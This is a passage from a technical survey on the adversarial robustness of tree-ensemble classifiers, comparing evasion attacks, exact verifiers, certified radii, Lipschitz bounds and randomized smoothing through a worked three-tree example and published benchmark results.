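Such searches can miss the first crossing when a line crosses the boundary more than once. Take the input (0.20, 0.45), which has a score of 0.1, and a random hit at (0.80, 0.30). Between them, the model predicts class −1 from x1 = 0.40 to 0.45, class +1 from there to 0.55, and class −1 again after that. A binary search first tests the midpoint, (0.50, 0.375), finds class +1, and discards the half of the line nearer the input. It ends just past x1 = 0.55, at a distance of 0.35. The first crossing is only 0.20 away, and r*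 is 0.05, because lowering x2 to 0.40 is enough to change the class. Projection doesn't help, because it finds the nearest point of a box that doesn't contain the closest adversarial example.

Projection also depends on good starting points. The RBA-Appr attack searches only boxes that contain training examples of another class. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) found that it gave an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.247 on breast-cancer, close to the exact value of 0.222, in under a millisecond per input. On MNIST it gave 0.983, compared with an exact value of 0.014, probably because even the most similar image of another digit differs at some pixels by almost the full range from black to white.

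### Changing one feature at a time

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues developed a fast attack for the ℓ0 distance, which is the number of changed features. At each step, the attack makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and it stops when the predicted class changes.

Finding the best change by brute force is slow. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 has up to 15,000 tests, so there are about as many changes to try. Scoring each change takes up to 4,000 comparisons, so one step can take 60 million. Kantchelian and colleagues replaced this search with *symbolic prediction*, which sends the input down each tree with one feature left undecided.

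When the input passes a test, the program also explores the "fail" branch and records which feature would have to change, and to what values, to reach it. It abandons any branch that requires changing a second feature. At each leaf it reaches, it records the feature, the interval of values and the difference from the tree's current output. Adding up these differences over all the trees gives the best single-feature change. The program visits each node at most once, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the model.

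At (0.50, 0.50), symbolic prediction produces three entries.

- x1 ≤ 0.45 lowers tree 1 by 1.1.
- x1 > 0.55 lowers tree 2 by 1.1.
- x2 ≤ 0.40 lowers tree 3 by 0.6.

The attack picks one of the changes to x1, and the score falls to 0.1. In the next step, it moves x2 to 0.40 or below, and the score falls to −0.5. The attack has changed two features, the true minimum in this model.

A greedy search can miss solutions that need several changes at once. If the most damaging leaf of a tree requires both x1 and x2 to change, neither change alone lowers that tree's output, so the search does not make the first one. Kantchelian and colleagues used the attack mainly for speed, to produce evading inputs for retraining and to give their integer program a starting solution on the hardened model.

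### The leaf-tuple attack

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed an attack that searches over leaves instead of inputs. An input's *leaf tuple* is the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. All inputs with the same leaf tuple lie in the same box and receive the same score.

1. Draw 20 random flipping inputs and pull each one towards x with a fine binary search. Carry out the remaining steps for each.
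2. Find the point of the current box that is nearest to x.
3. List the trees whose leaf boxes have an edge at that point. Only these hold the point back, so replacing a leaf in any other tree can't bring it closer.
4. For each listed tree, find the other leaves that overlap the boxes of all the remaining trees. Each one gives a new leaf tuple that some input can reach.
5. Compute the new scores by subtracting the old leaf value and adding the new one. Among the tuples that still flip the prediction, move to the one nearest to x.
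6. Repeat until no replacement is closer, then try up to 300 small random changes to escape.

The attack starts at (0.30, 0.35), which falls in the left leaf of all three trees. The point in those leaves' shared box nearest to the original input is (0.45, 0.40), where splits in trees 1 and 3 bound the box. Switching tree 1 to its right leaf raises the score to 0.6, and switching tree 3 raises it to 0.1. Neither switch flips the prediction, so the attack stops at the exact radius of 0.10.

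Replacing one leaf can move the input far, which helps where boundary searches get stuck. In a two-feature example from Zhang and colleagues, an attack that follows the boundary stays where it is because it would have to move away from x before it could reach a closer corner. The leaf-tuple attack reaches that corner by changing one leaf.

Trees often share thresholds, especially on image data, where pixels take few values. If two trees both split at x1 = 0.45, moving an input across that threshold changes its leaf in both. The attack therefore allows several trees to change leaves together when the input crosses a threshold they share.

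When the search stops, every closer replacement raises the score enough to restore the original class. Combining several of them raises the score even more, so it can't give a closer flipping input. But the best solution may use leaves that never appeared among the closer replacements. At (0.20, 0.45), a search that starts from (0.80, 0.30) has the right-hand leaf in trees 1 and 2. Reaching the better box requires the left-hand leaf in both, and the input passes through class +1 on the way. From that start, replacing one leaf at a time would leave the distance at 0.35, seven times r*. The 20 starts and the random changes at the end make such a failure less likely but don't exclude it.

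Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing steps, with the random changes switched off. On MNIST, moving one feature at a time gave an average ℓ2 distance of 0.229. Trying every leaf of every tree gave 0.081 but took 2.37 seconds per image. The leaf-tuple attack reached 0.108 in 0.105 seconds.

### How far attacks overstate the radius

In 2019, Chen and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' attack on the boosted models that Chen's group had certified. For three of the ordinary models, the table compares the attack's average ℓ∞ radii with the certified and exact averages given earlier.

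| Dataset | Certified radius | Exact radius | Attack radius | Attack ÷ exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| breast-cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 1.05 |
| MNIST* | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.070 | 6.4 |
| webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 35 |

The asterisk again marks an exact average over only 50 inputs. On breast-cancer, the two bounds are nearly equal, but on webspam the attack radius is about 35 times the exact one. Anyone relying on the attack alone would think the webspam model tolerates changes of almost 3% of each feature's range, when on average a change of less than 0.1% is enough to alter its prediction. On the other six datasets, the attack radius is between 1.3 and 5.4 times the exact one.

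The attack radius was closer to the exact radius for all nine robustly trained models than for their ordinary counterparts, which distorts comparisons between models. On webspam, robust training raised the exact radius about 20 times, from 0.00076 to 0.015, but raised the attack radius only from 0.027 to 0.048. Comparing one model's certified radius with another's attack radius is even more misleading. The robust webspam model's certified radius of 0.011 looks worse than the ordinary model's attack radius of 0.027, although the robust model's exact radius is about 20 times as large.

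Zhang and colleagues attacked the same models in 2020 with several methods. SignOPT, a successor to the attack of Cheng and co-authors, and HopSkipJump need only the model's predicted labels. Cube, which Andriushchenko and Hein introduced in 2019, needs the model's scores. It moves a few randomly chosen features to the edge of the ℓ∞ ball and keeps the change if the margin falls. The leaf-tuple attack needs access to the whole model.

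| Dataset | SignOPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | Leaf-tuple | Exact | Leaf-tuple ÷ exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| breast-cancer | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 1.06 |
| diabetes | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 1.05 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.065 | 1.49 |
| MNIST* | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 2.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST* | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 2.15 |
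| webspam | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 1.25 |
| HIGGS* | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

The exact averages differ slightly from those of Chen and colleagues, presumably because the test inputs differ, so each attack should be compared with the exact radius from its own study. The ratios in the rows with asterisks are again only approximate, so the 1.00 for HIGGS doesn't show that the attack was exact. The webspam values are published only as 0.001 and 0.0008, and with that much rounding the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 2.

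The leaf-tuple attack reduced the error on webspam from a factor of about 35 to at most 2, and it beat the other attacks on every dataset. It took 0.24 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 375 seconds for the integer program, and 0.04 seconds per input on HIGGS, compared with 52 minutes. On the robustly trained models, its radii were between 1.01 and 1.43 times the exact ones.

The results of label-only attacks are erratic. On MNIST, SignOPT's radius was nearly three times the radius Chen and colleagues reported for its predecessor, but on webspam it was half the predecessor's. Settings and starting points evidently matter a lot, so a large radius from a single label-only run is weak evidence of robustness.

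### Learning from earlier attacks

Evaluating a model's robustness means attacking thousands of inputs, and the successful attacks tend to change the same features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 adversarial examples each for an MNIST model and a webspam model. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

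The method runs a few hundred attacks, counts how often each feature changes, and selects the ones that change most often, starting with 5% of all features. A statistical test estimates how many flipping inputs a search restricted to these features would miss. If it would miss too many, the method enlarges the selection, up to 40%.

For each new input, the method fixes all the other features at their current values and prunes the trees, keeping only the branch the input takes at each test of a fixed feature. It then runs either the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues or the best-first search of Veritas on the smaller model. Any input it finds that flips the smaller model's prediction also flips the full model's, because the two models give the same output whenever the fixed features keep their values.

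The full model may have a flipping input even when the search finds none for the pruned model. Suppose that earlier attacks on the three-tree model had changed only x2. At (0.50, 0.50), pruning would turn trees 1 and 2 into the constants 0.5 and 0.4. The lowest possible score would be 0.6, so the search would correctly find no flipping input for the pruned model, although the full model has one at 0.10. Cascioli and colleagues therefore also offer a mixed version, which repeats the search on the full model whenever the pruned search finds nothing or runs out of time.

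For XGBoost models on ten datasets, pruning made the integer program 2.4 to 6.6 times faster, and the mixed version made it 1.6 to 5.5 times faster. Pruning made Veritas up to 20 times faster, and the mixed version made it up to 3.8 times faster. Across all experiments, including random forests, the pruned search missed a flipping input for 6.4% of inputs on average and 11.8% at worst. Relying on the pruned search alone would therefore overstate accuracy under attack by roughly that many percentage points. The mixed version finds every flipping input that the full search can find.

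### Attacks on tabular models since 2025

In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) use only predicted labels to attack models that take mixed numerical and categorical data. Their method ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It changes the input until the label flips, narrows the gap by bisection, and then moves features back one at a time. Across five datasets, with at most ten iterations, it succeeded on 95.8% to 100% of inputs for XGBoost and 96.0% to 100% for CatBoost.

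These rates are hard to interpret because the results table gives no distances. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker can flip a prediction of any model that ever predicts more than one class, however large its robust radii. Some of the flipped predictions may also be correct for the changed inputs. In one dataset, the task is to predict who has won a game of tic-tac-toe, and changing a single square can change the right answer. Kazoom and colleagues note that small changes can also directly alter the outcome in another dataset, which records weights on a balance scale.

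*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a better control, comparing ℓ∞-bounded attacks on network traffic classifiers with random noise of the same size. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, the attack on XGBoost at ε = 0.50 succeeded on 64.7% of inputs and noise on 26.1%. The largest difference, 52 percentage points, came at ε = 0.10. On another dataset, noise did almost as well as the attack against TabICL, a pretrained tabular model, at the larger budgets, so the high success rate there is little evidence of how well the attack works. The attacker may change every feature, including ones that could not be changed in real traffic, and the paper limits its conclusions accordingly.

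*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* runs three attacks on XGBoost and random forests for phishing and network-intrusion data. Square Attack and ZOO use scores, and HopSkipJump uses labels. Using several attacks helps because they fail for different reasons. On the intrusion data, retraining XGBoost on examples from Square Attack also improved its resistance to ZOO and HopSkipJump.

Silva and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack, another label-only method, and required both to produce examples that satisfy the data's constraints, which added little time. Boundary Attack's examples were closer to the original inputs, but HopSkipJump produced about four times as many, so the distances cover different sets of inputs. If the additional inputs were harder to get misclassified, HopSkipJump's typical distance could be larger even if it did better on every input that both attacks succeeded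 on.

These studies evaluate an attack by its success rate or by comparing it with noise or other attacks. These measures can expose a weak attack, but they don't show how far the distances it finds are above r*. Under realistic constraints, even the ranking of attacks is unsettled. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded in their 2025 review that the field lacks a clear understanding of what makes a gradient-free attack effective on tabular data.

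Checking an attack against exact answers is often practical. In the experiments of Cascioli and colleagues, solving the integer program for 10,000 inputs to an XGBoost model took 7.7 minutes on the fastest dataset and 3.7 hours on the slowest, or between 0.05 and 1.3 seconds per input. A few hundred exact radii would be enough to show whether a new attack overstates them by 5% or by a factor of 35.

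### Certified, broken or undecided

An evaluation can combine both kinds of bound by sorting the correctly classified test points into three groups at a chosen ε. A fast certificate identifies *certified* points, and an attack designed for trees identifies *broken* points by finding an input within ε that changes the predicted class. An exact verifier with a time limit then assigns as many of the remaining points as it can to these two groups, and the rest are *undecided*.

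Together with the share of misclassified points, the three shares add up to 100%. A report should state the solver and its time limit, ε, the distance and scaling, and the attack and its settings. Attacking a sample of the certified points is also worthwhile, because an input that changes the prediction inside a certified radius means that the verifier has a bug or that the two programs are not evaluating the same model.

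Keeping both radii for every point allows re-sorting at any ε without new computation. The table does this for three inputs to the three-tree model, all assumed to belong to class +1. The certified radii come from the tree-by-tree bound and the attack radii from line searches.

| Input | Certified radius | Attack radius | r* | Status at ε = 0.08 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.10 | undecided |
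| (0.20, 0.45) | just under 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | undecided |
| (0.30, 0.90) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | certified |

Of the two undecided points, the first is robust, but the bound is too loose to prove it, and the second has an adversarial example that the attack is too weak to find. An exact verifier would decide both correctly.

A large undecided share can come from either problem, and averages on real data suggest which is more likely. On webspam at ε = 0.01, the ordinary model's certified radii are mostly too small to prove robustness and the 2019 attack's radii are mostly too large to disprove it, so many points would remain undecided. Since the exact radius averages 0.00076, nearly all of them must be fragile, and the leaf-tuple attack would break most of them. The tree-by-tree bound was the problem for the MNIST 2-versus-6 model of Andriushchenko and Hein, where it certified none of the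 robust points.

A gap also appears when the attack and the verifier use different perturbation sets. If the attack keeps linked features consistent, such as a debt total and its components, but the verifier uses a plain box that ignores those links, then for some points no valid attack will change the prediction and the verifier will still fail to certify them. Running the attack or the verifier for longer will not settle these points until both use the same set.

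If an exact search of all undecided points would take too long, a random sample of them can be used to estimate the true robust accuracy. Suppose that out of 1,000 test points the model gets 40 wrong, the verifier certifies 520, the attack breaks 190, and 250 remain undecided. The true robust accuracy is then between 52% and 77%. If an exact verifier settles 50 randomly chosen undecided points and breaks 45 of them, the attack is missing many points that can be broken, and the true robust accuracy is probably between 53% and 57%. This narrower range is a statistical estimate. The proved lower bound rises only from 52% to 52.5%, because the exact verifier certified the other five sampled points.

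## Lipschitz constants of tree ensembles: why they are infinite and how to get finite ones

When many points remain undecided, another kind of bound looks attractive. For some neural networks, a single number known in advance certifies every input, and each certificate then costs only one run of the model. That number is the *Lipschitz constant* L, the smallest value for which

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

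holds for every pair of inputs. A positive score F(x) can't fall to zero within a distance of F(x)/L, so the margin divided by L is a certified radius. L depends on the choice of distance, so an L for ℓ2 gives a radius in ℓ2.

For models with several scores, Brau and colleagues compute a certified radius by dividing the gap between the two highest scores by L and by a further factor, which is 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a similar radius. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) had already shown that no larger radius can be certified if nothing about the scores is known except L.

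### One jump is enough

The score of the three-tree model jumps by 1.1 at x1 = 0.45. Between an input on that threshold and one a small distance t past it, the ratio of score change to distance is 1.1/t. This ratio grows without bound as t approaches zero, so no finite Lipschitz constant L exists and the certified radius is zero.

The same happens for every hard-split ensemble whose score is not constant. The straight line between two inputs with different scores passes through finitely many boxes, so the score must jump somewhere along it. Inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close, but their scores still differ by the height of the jump. L is therefore either zero or infinite in any of the usual distances. Chandra and colleagues attribute the global non-robustness of tree ensembles to these discontinuities, and their bound of L/2 on the size of a glitch is infinite for such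 models.

Computing L only near the input helps very little. The score is constant within 0.05 of (0.50, 0.50), so the local L is zero and the prediction is safe there. But once the region includes a jump, the local L is infinite, so this method certifies only the distance to the nearest jump, which can be tiny. The 300-tree HIGGS model of Chen and colleagues has up to 76,500 thresholds. If they were spread evenly over features scaled from 0 to 1, the nearest would typically be about 0.0000065 from the input, far below the model's average exact radius of 0.0028.

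The leaf values do give a finite limit on how much the score can change. The outputs of trees 1, 2 and 3 can change by at most 1.1, 1.1 and 0.6, so the score can change by at most 2.8. (The true maximum is 1.7, from −0.5 to 1.2.) But this limit is the same for an input change of 0.001 as for a change of 1. It can certify a point only if the point's margin is larger than the limit, which is impossible in a model that predicts both classes.

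The infinite constant comes from the score, not the decisions. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) replaces a classifier's score with the distance to its decision boundary, which also works for trees. Let s(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of the other class, with a minus sign if x belongs to class −1. A straight line between inputs of different classes must cross the boundary, so s can't change by more than the distance travelled, and its L is 1. At (0.50, 0.50), s is 0.10, and the certificate 0.10/1 is exact. But computing s means finding r*, which is the original problem.

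### Lipschitz conditions in training

Papers on boosting often use "Lipschitz" or "smooth" to describe the loss as a function of the prediction. For example, *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that trains boosted trees in several rounds and gives each round the current prediction as an extra feature. The paper uses a smoothness constant of 1 for the squared-error loss and 1/4 for the log-loss. These constants limit how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the prediction changes. They do not depend on where the trees split, so they do not bound how much a small change to the input can change the prediction. Putting 1/4 into the certificate would give a radius of 1.2/0.25 = 4.8, several times the width of the whole feature range.

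To prove their fastest convergence rate, Haimovich and colleagues also assume that the corrections available to the trees vary smoothly with the current predictions. Soft splits satisfy this assumption, but hard splits generally violate it. In experiments on five datasets with ordinary trees, the predictions still converged at a roughly geometric rate, though progress levelled off on two of them. Haimovich and colleagues take this as evidence that large ensembles are approximately smooth. Even if they are, the result concerns how predictions change from one training round to the next, and the finished model's output can still jump at every threshold.

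### Inputs on a grid

The proof that L is infinite relies on pairs of inputs that are arbitrarily close. If a feature takes only discrete values, such as a number of children or missed payments, no such pairs exist. Brau and colleagues define the Lipschitz condition for any set with a distance, so it also applies to a grid of such values.

Suppose both features of the three-tree model are multiples of 0.1. Let h be this spacing and J the largest score change in one step along one feature. Two grid points at an ℓ1 distance of kh are k steps apart, and each step changes the score by at most J. The total change is therefore at most kJ, which is J/h times the distance, so L is J/h.

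Here the largest one-step change is 1.1, between x1 = 0.4 and 0.5 and again between 0.5 and 0.6. L is therefore 1.1/0.1 = 11, and the certificate at (0.5, 0.5) is 1.2/11 = 0.109. The nearest flip on the grid is at (0.4, 0.4), an ℓ1 distance of 0.2. No grid point lies at a distance between 0.109 and 0.2, so the certificate covers every grid point closer than the flip. At (0.3, 0.9), where the score is 0.1, the certificate is only 0.009. This is less than one step, so it covers no neighboring grid points, although the nearest flip is five steps away.

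For ℓ∞ changes, one step can move both features at once. The score changes by 1.7 between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), so L is 17 and the certificate is 0.071, which covers only the input itself.

The number of certified steps is at most F(x)/J for any grid spacing. With a spacing of 0.01, the jump at 0.45 is still 1.1, so L rises to 110 and the certified radius falls to 0.011, while the nearest point where the prediction flips is at an ℓ1 distance of 0.15. The 32-bit floating-point numbers also form a grid, so every deployed ensemble technically has a finite constant. Near 0.45, these numbers are about 3 × 10^−8 apart, which makes L about 37 million and the certified radius about 3 × 10^−8.

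In a large ensemble, J takes work to compute because it is a maximum over all neighbouring pairs of inputs. A quick upper bound comes from adding up, for each grid step, the difference between the highest and lowest leaves of each tree with a threshold inside that step. If 100 trees split between the same two values and each tree's output can change by 0.2, this bound on J is 20, which probably exceeds every margin in the model. So the method is most useful when features take few values and few trees split at the same place.

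### Soft splits

A *soft split* replaces the jump with a ramp. With a ramp of width w = 0.02, tree 1 gives −0.6 up to x1 = 0.44, then rises linearly to +0.5 at x1 = 0.46 and stays there. A jump of height J becomes a slope of J/w, which for tree 1 is 1.1/0.02 = 55. Tree 2 has a slope of the same size, but its ramp doesn't overlap with tree 1's. Tree 3's slope is 0.6/0.02 = 30.

For ℓ1 changes, L is the steepest of these slopes, 55. For ℓ∞ changes, both features can move at once and their slopes add up, so L is 85. The soft model scores 1.2 at (0.50, 0.50), so its certified ℓ∞ radius is 1.2/85 = 0.014, while its exact radius is 0.093. The certified radius is smaller because the calculation uses the steepest slope for the whole path, although the score does not change for the first 0.04.

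Wider ramps improve the certificate. With w = 0.1, L falls to 17 and the certified radius rises to 0.071, close to the soft model's exact radius of 0.088. But the soft model differs from the original, so its certificates may not hold for the original. At (0.50, 0.41), the soft model scores 0.96, which certifies a radius of 0.056, but the original model's prediction flips at (0.45, 0.40), only 0.05 away.

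A certificate for the soft model can carry over to the original if one subtracts the largest possible difference between their scores. When ramps on the same feature do not overlap, a soft stump differs from its hard version by at most half a jump. In the example, this is at most 0.55 from x1 and 0.30 from x2, or 0.85 in total, so the original score is positive wherever the soft score is above 0.85. This gives the original model a radius of (1.2 − 0.85)/17 = 0.021 at (0.50, 0.50), a fifth of r*. The certificate is valid but weaker than the tree-by-tree bound, which gives 0.05.

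In deeper trees, several ramps can affect the output at once. A soft split outputs μA + (1 − μ)B, where A and B are the outputs of its two branches and μ is the weight of the left one. Moving the input by an ℓ∞ distance d changes μ by at most d/w, which changes the split's output by at most Jd/w if no two leaves of the tree differ by more than J. A and B may also change, but the split averages those changes, so together they add at most the larger of the two. Each level therefore adds at most J/w to the Lipschitz constant L, and a tree of depth D has L ≤ DJ/w.

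The Lipschitz bound for a boosted ensemble is the sum of the constants of its trees. For 500 trees of depth 6 with leaf values between −0.1 and 0.1 and ramps of width 0.02, the bound is 500 × 6 × 0.2/0.02 = 30,000. Even for a prediction with a margin of 3, this bound certifies a radius of only 0.0001.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, give a bound of this type for a single soft tree that outputs class probabilities. A ramp that extends a distance h to either side of its threshold contributes 1/h, and L is the largest sum of these contributions along any path from root to leaf. When the leading class is ahead by Δ, they certify an ℓ∞ radius of Δ/(2L), provided the inputs stay within the range seen in training. Their L limits the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. The lead can't shrink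 by more than that sum, so the larger radius Δ/L would also be valid.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez set the ramp widths for deeper trees by resampling the training data and measuring how much the best threshold varies. A threshold that varies little gets a narrow ramp, and one narrow ramp can dominate the Lipschitz constant of the whole tree. Their final predictions combine evidence from up to K leaves, and the bound for these predictions grows with both K and depth.

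*Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that grows much faster with D, for trees that split softly on weighted sums of features. If the average node outputs for two groups of people differ by at most ε at every node, the average tree outputs differ by at most D × 2^D × ε. This is a bound on group averages, not a Lipschitz constant. For two inputs whose node outputs differ by at most ε everywhere, the averaging argument above gives only 2Dε, because leaf values of length 1 are at most 2 apart.

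The table shows how these bounds grow. The radius column uses the formula with the factor of 2, ramps that extend 0.01 to either side, and a lead of 0.6.

| Depth | L for class probabilities | Certified radius | Group averages | Two particular inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0030 | 2ε | 2ε |
| 4 | 400 | 0.00075 | 64ε | 8ε |
| 8 | 800 | 0.000375 | 2,048ε | 16ε |

### Averaging over random noise

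*Randomized smoothing* replaces the model with its average or majority output under random noise added to the input. It works for any ensemble, regardless of tree depth. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each feature, the same argument gives the Lipschitz constant for both the average score and the majority vote.

Let q be any function with values between 0 and 1, let Z be a vector of independent standard normal variables, and let p(x) be the average of q(x + σZ) over Z. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹ its inverse and φ its density.

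1. The slope of p in a direction u of length 1 is the average of (u·Z) × q(x + σZ), divided by σ. This follows from differentiating the Gaussian density.
2. The quantity u·Z is itself a standard normal number. With the average of q fixed at p, the average in step 1 is largest if q is 1 for the highest values of u·Z and 0 for the rest. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).
3. The slope of p is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ in any direction.

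For the average score, set q to (F − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest scores. The density φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), so the average score has an ℓ2 constant of at most

L = (max − min)/(σ√(2π)).

In the three-tree model with σ = 0.1, L = 1.7/(0.1 × 2.507) = 6.8. The average score at (0.50, 0.50) is 0.43, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.43/6.8 = 0.063. Using the original score of 1.2 would be wrong because L applies to the averaged model.

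For the vote, q is 1 where the original model predicts class +1 and 0 elsewhere, so p is the share of noisy copies that vote for +1. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which cancels the factor in step 3, so Φ⁻¹(p) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. The majority changes at p = 1/2, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses this radius for tree models.

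The noise level affects the two certificates differently, as the values at (0.50, 0.50) show.

| σ | Average score | L | Radius from average | Share voting +1 | Radius from vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1.19 | 33.9 | 0.035 | 0.999999996 | 0.116 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 13.6 | 0.062 | 0.993 | 0.122 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 6.8 | 0.063 | 0.902 | 0.129 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 0.039 | 0.752 | 0.136 |

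More noise lowers L but also lowers the average score, so the radius from the average first rises and then falls. The radius from the vote exceeds the original model's exact ℓ2 radius of 0.112 in every row. This is possible because the vote's radius applies to the smoothed model, which can predict differently from the original. At (0.45, 0.40), the original model predicts class −1, but with σ = 0.1 about 67% of the noisy copies vote for +1, so the smoothed model predicts +1. The certificate therefore holds only if the deployed model predicts by this vote.

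For most models, the vote share has to be estimated by sampling. Horváth and colleagues give 100,000 samples per input and a confidence of 99.9% as typical. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the share can only be shown to exceed about 0.99993 at that confidence, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. At σ = 0.02, this is 0.076 instead of the 0.116 in the table. For ensembles of one-split trees, Horváth and colleagues avoid sampling by computing the share exactly. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still list heavy computation and probabilistic guarantees as the main drawbacks of the general method.

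Adding independent uniform noise between −λ and λ to each feature gives a finite Lipschitz constant in the ℓ1 norm. Moving the input by t along one feature shifts the box of noisy copies, and a share t/(2λ) of the box leaves the old region, so the vote share p changes by at most t/(2λ). When several features change, these bounds add up. The ℓ1 constant of p is therefore 1/(2λ), and the certified radius is 2λ(p − 1/2), as Horváth and colleagues also state. At (0.50, 0.50) with λ = 0.2, 81.25% of the copies vote for +1, and the radius is 0.125. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius cannot exceed λ.

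By the same argument, the average score under uniform noise has an ℓ1 Lipschitz constant of (max − min)/(2λ), here 4.25. The average score is 0.225, so its certified radius is only 0.225/4.25 ≈ 0.053.

### Measuring distance through the trees

Changing the distance can also make L finite. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (Mahler, 2026) measures the distance between two inputs by the paths they take through a forest. Each internal node has a weight, such as how much its split improved the fit in training. To compute the distance δ, one adds up the weights of the nodes on the path between the two leaves that the inputs reach in each tree, sums these totals over all trees, and divides by the total weight of all nodes.

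If the three trees of the running model have equal weights, δ is the share of trees that send the two inputs to different leaves. Inputs at x1 = 0.449 and 0.451 with the same x2 are 1/3 apart, because only tree 1 separates them. The inputs (0.46, 0.50) and (0.54, 0.90) are at distance zero. Because δ also jumps at the thresholds, the score no longer jumps over an arbitrarily small distance.

Mahler represents each input by a list of numbers, one per node, such that the squared Euclidean distance between two lists equals δ. He then fits a new linear model with weight vector w to these lists. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its score changes by at most ‖w‖ × √δ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the prediction stays the same for every input with δ < (margin/‖w‖)².

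This certificate applies to the refitted linear model, not the forest. One could instead keep the original leaf values, because the ensemble's score is also linear in these lists if all split nodes have positive weight. For the three-tree model with equal node weights, the smallest ‖w‖ that reproduces the original score with a separate constant term is 2.89. The certificate at (0.50, 0.50) then covers δ < (1.2/2.89)² = 0.17. Every other input is either at distance 0 or at least 1/3 away, so the certificate covers only the box that already contains the input.

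Mahler stresses that δ is not a distance between raw inputs, so a robust accuracy at δ = 0.1 isn't comparable with a certified accuracy at ε = 0.1. To convert one into the other, a verifier must find the largest δ within ε of the input, which requires checking which leaves the perturbation set can reach. After that check, it can add up the leaf values directly. In the example, the converted certificate holds only up to just below ε = 0.05, so it is no better than the tree-by-tree bound.

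### When the constant is worth computing

The table compares each certificate at (0.50, 0.50) with the exact radius of the model it describes.

| Model | Distance | L | Certified radius | Exact radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, inputs on a 0.1 grid | ℓ1 | 11 | 0.109 | 0.20 |
| Soft splits, w = 0.02 | ℓ∞ | 85 | 0.014 | 0.093 |
| Average score, Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | ℓ2 | 6.8 | 0.063 | 0.161 |
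| Vote, Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | ℓ2 | 10, for Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.129 | 0.172 |
| Vote, uniform noise, λ = 0.2 | ℓ1 | 2.5, for p | 0.125 | 0.167 |

For an ordinary ensemble and a box of permitted changes, reasoning directly about leaf boxes is a better choice than using a Lipschitz bound, because it uses the position of each threshold, which a single constant doesn't capture. The tree-by-tree bound is also fast enough that a Lipschitz bound would save little time.

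A Lipschitz bound makes more sense if the deployed model is soft or smoothed, because such a model no longer has a constant score on each leaf box. Smoothing may also suit ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, where a box around the permitted changes includes many that the attacker can't make. On a coarse grid, J/h gives one guarantee for all pairs of inputs, unlike a certificate around a single test point.

The two methods can also work together when a neural network computes the features that the trees use. Suppose no output of the network changes by more than twice the largest change to its input, and a box verifier certifies the trees for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.09 around the computed features. Then the whole system is certified for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.09/2 = 0.045 around the raw input. This certificate requires a proven Lipschitz constant for the network, here 2. Brau and colleagues note that multiplying the constants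 of the layers takes little computation and gives a valid constant, but usually one that is much too large unless the designers limited each layer's constant from the start.

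## Certificates for ℓ1, ℓ2 and categorical changes

The fast ℓ∞ certificates depend on each feature having its own limit. In ℓ1 and ℓ2, all features share one limit, so changing one feature reduces how much the others can change. At (0.50, 0.50) in the three-tree model, the smallest change that flips the prediction lowers x1 by 0.05 and x2 by 0.10. Its size is 0.10 in ℓ∞, 0.112 in ℓ2 and 0.15 in ℓ1.

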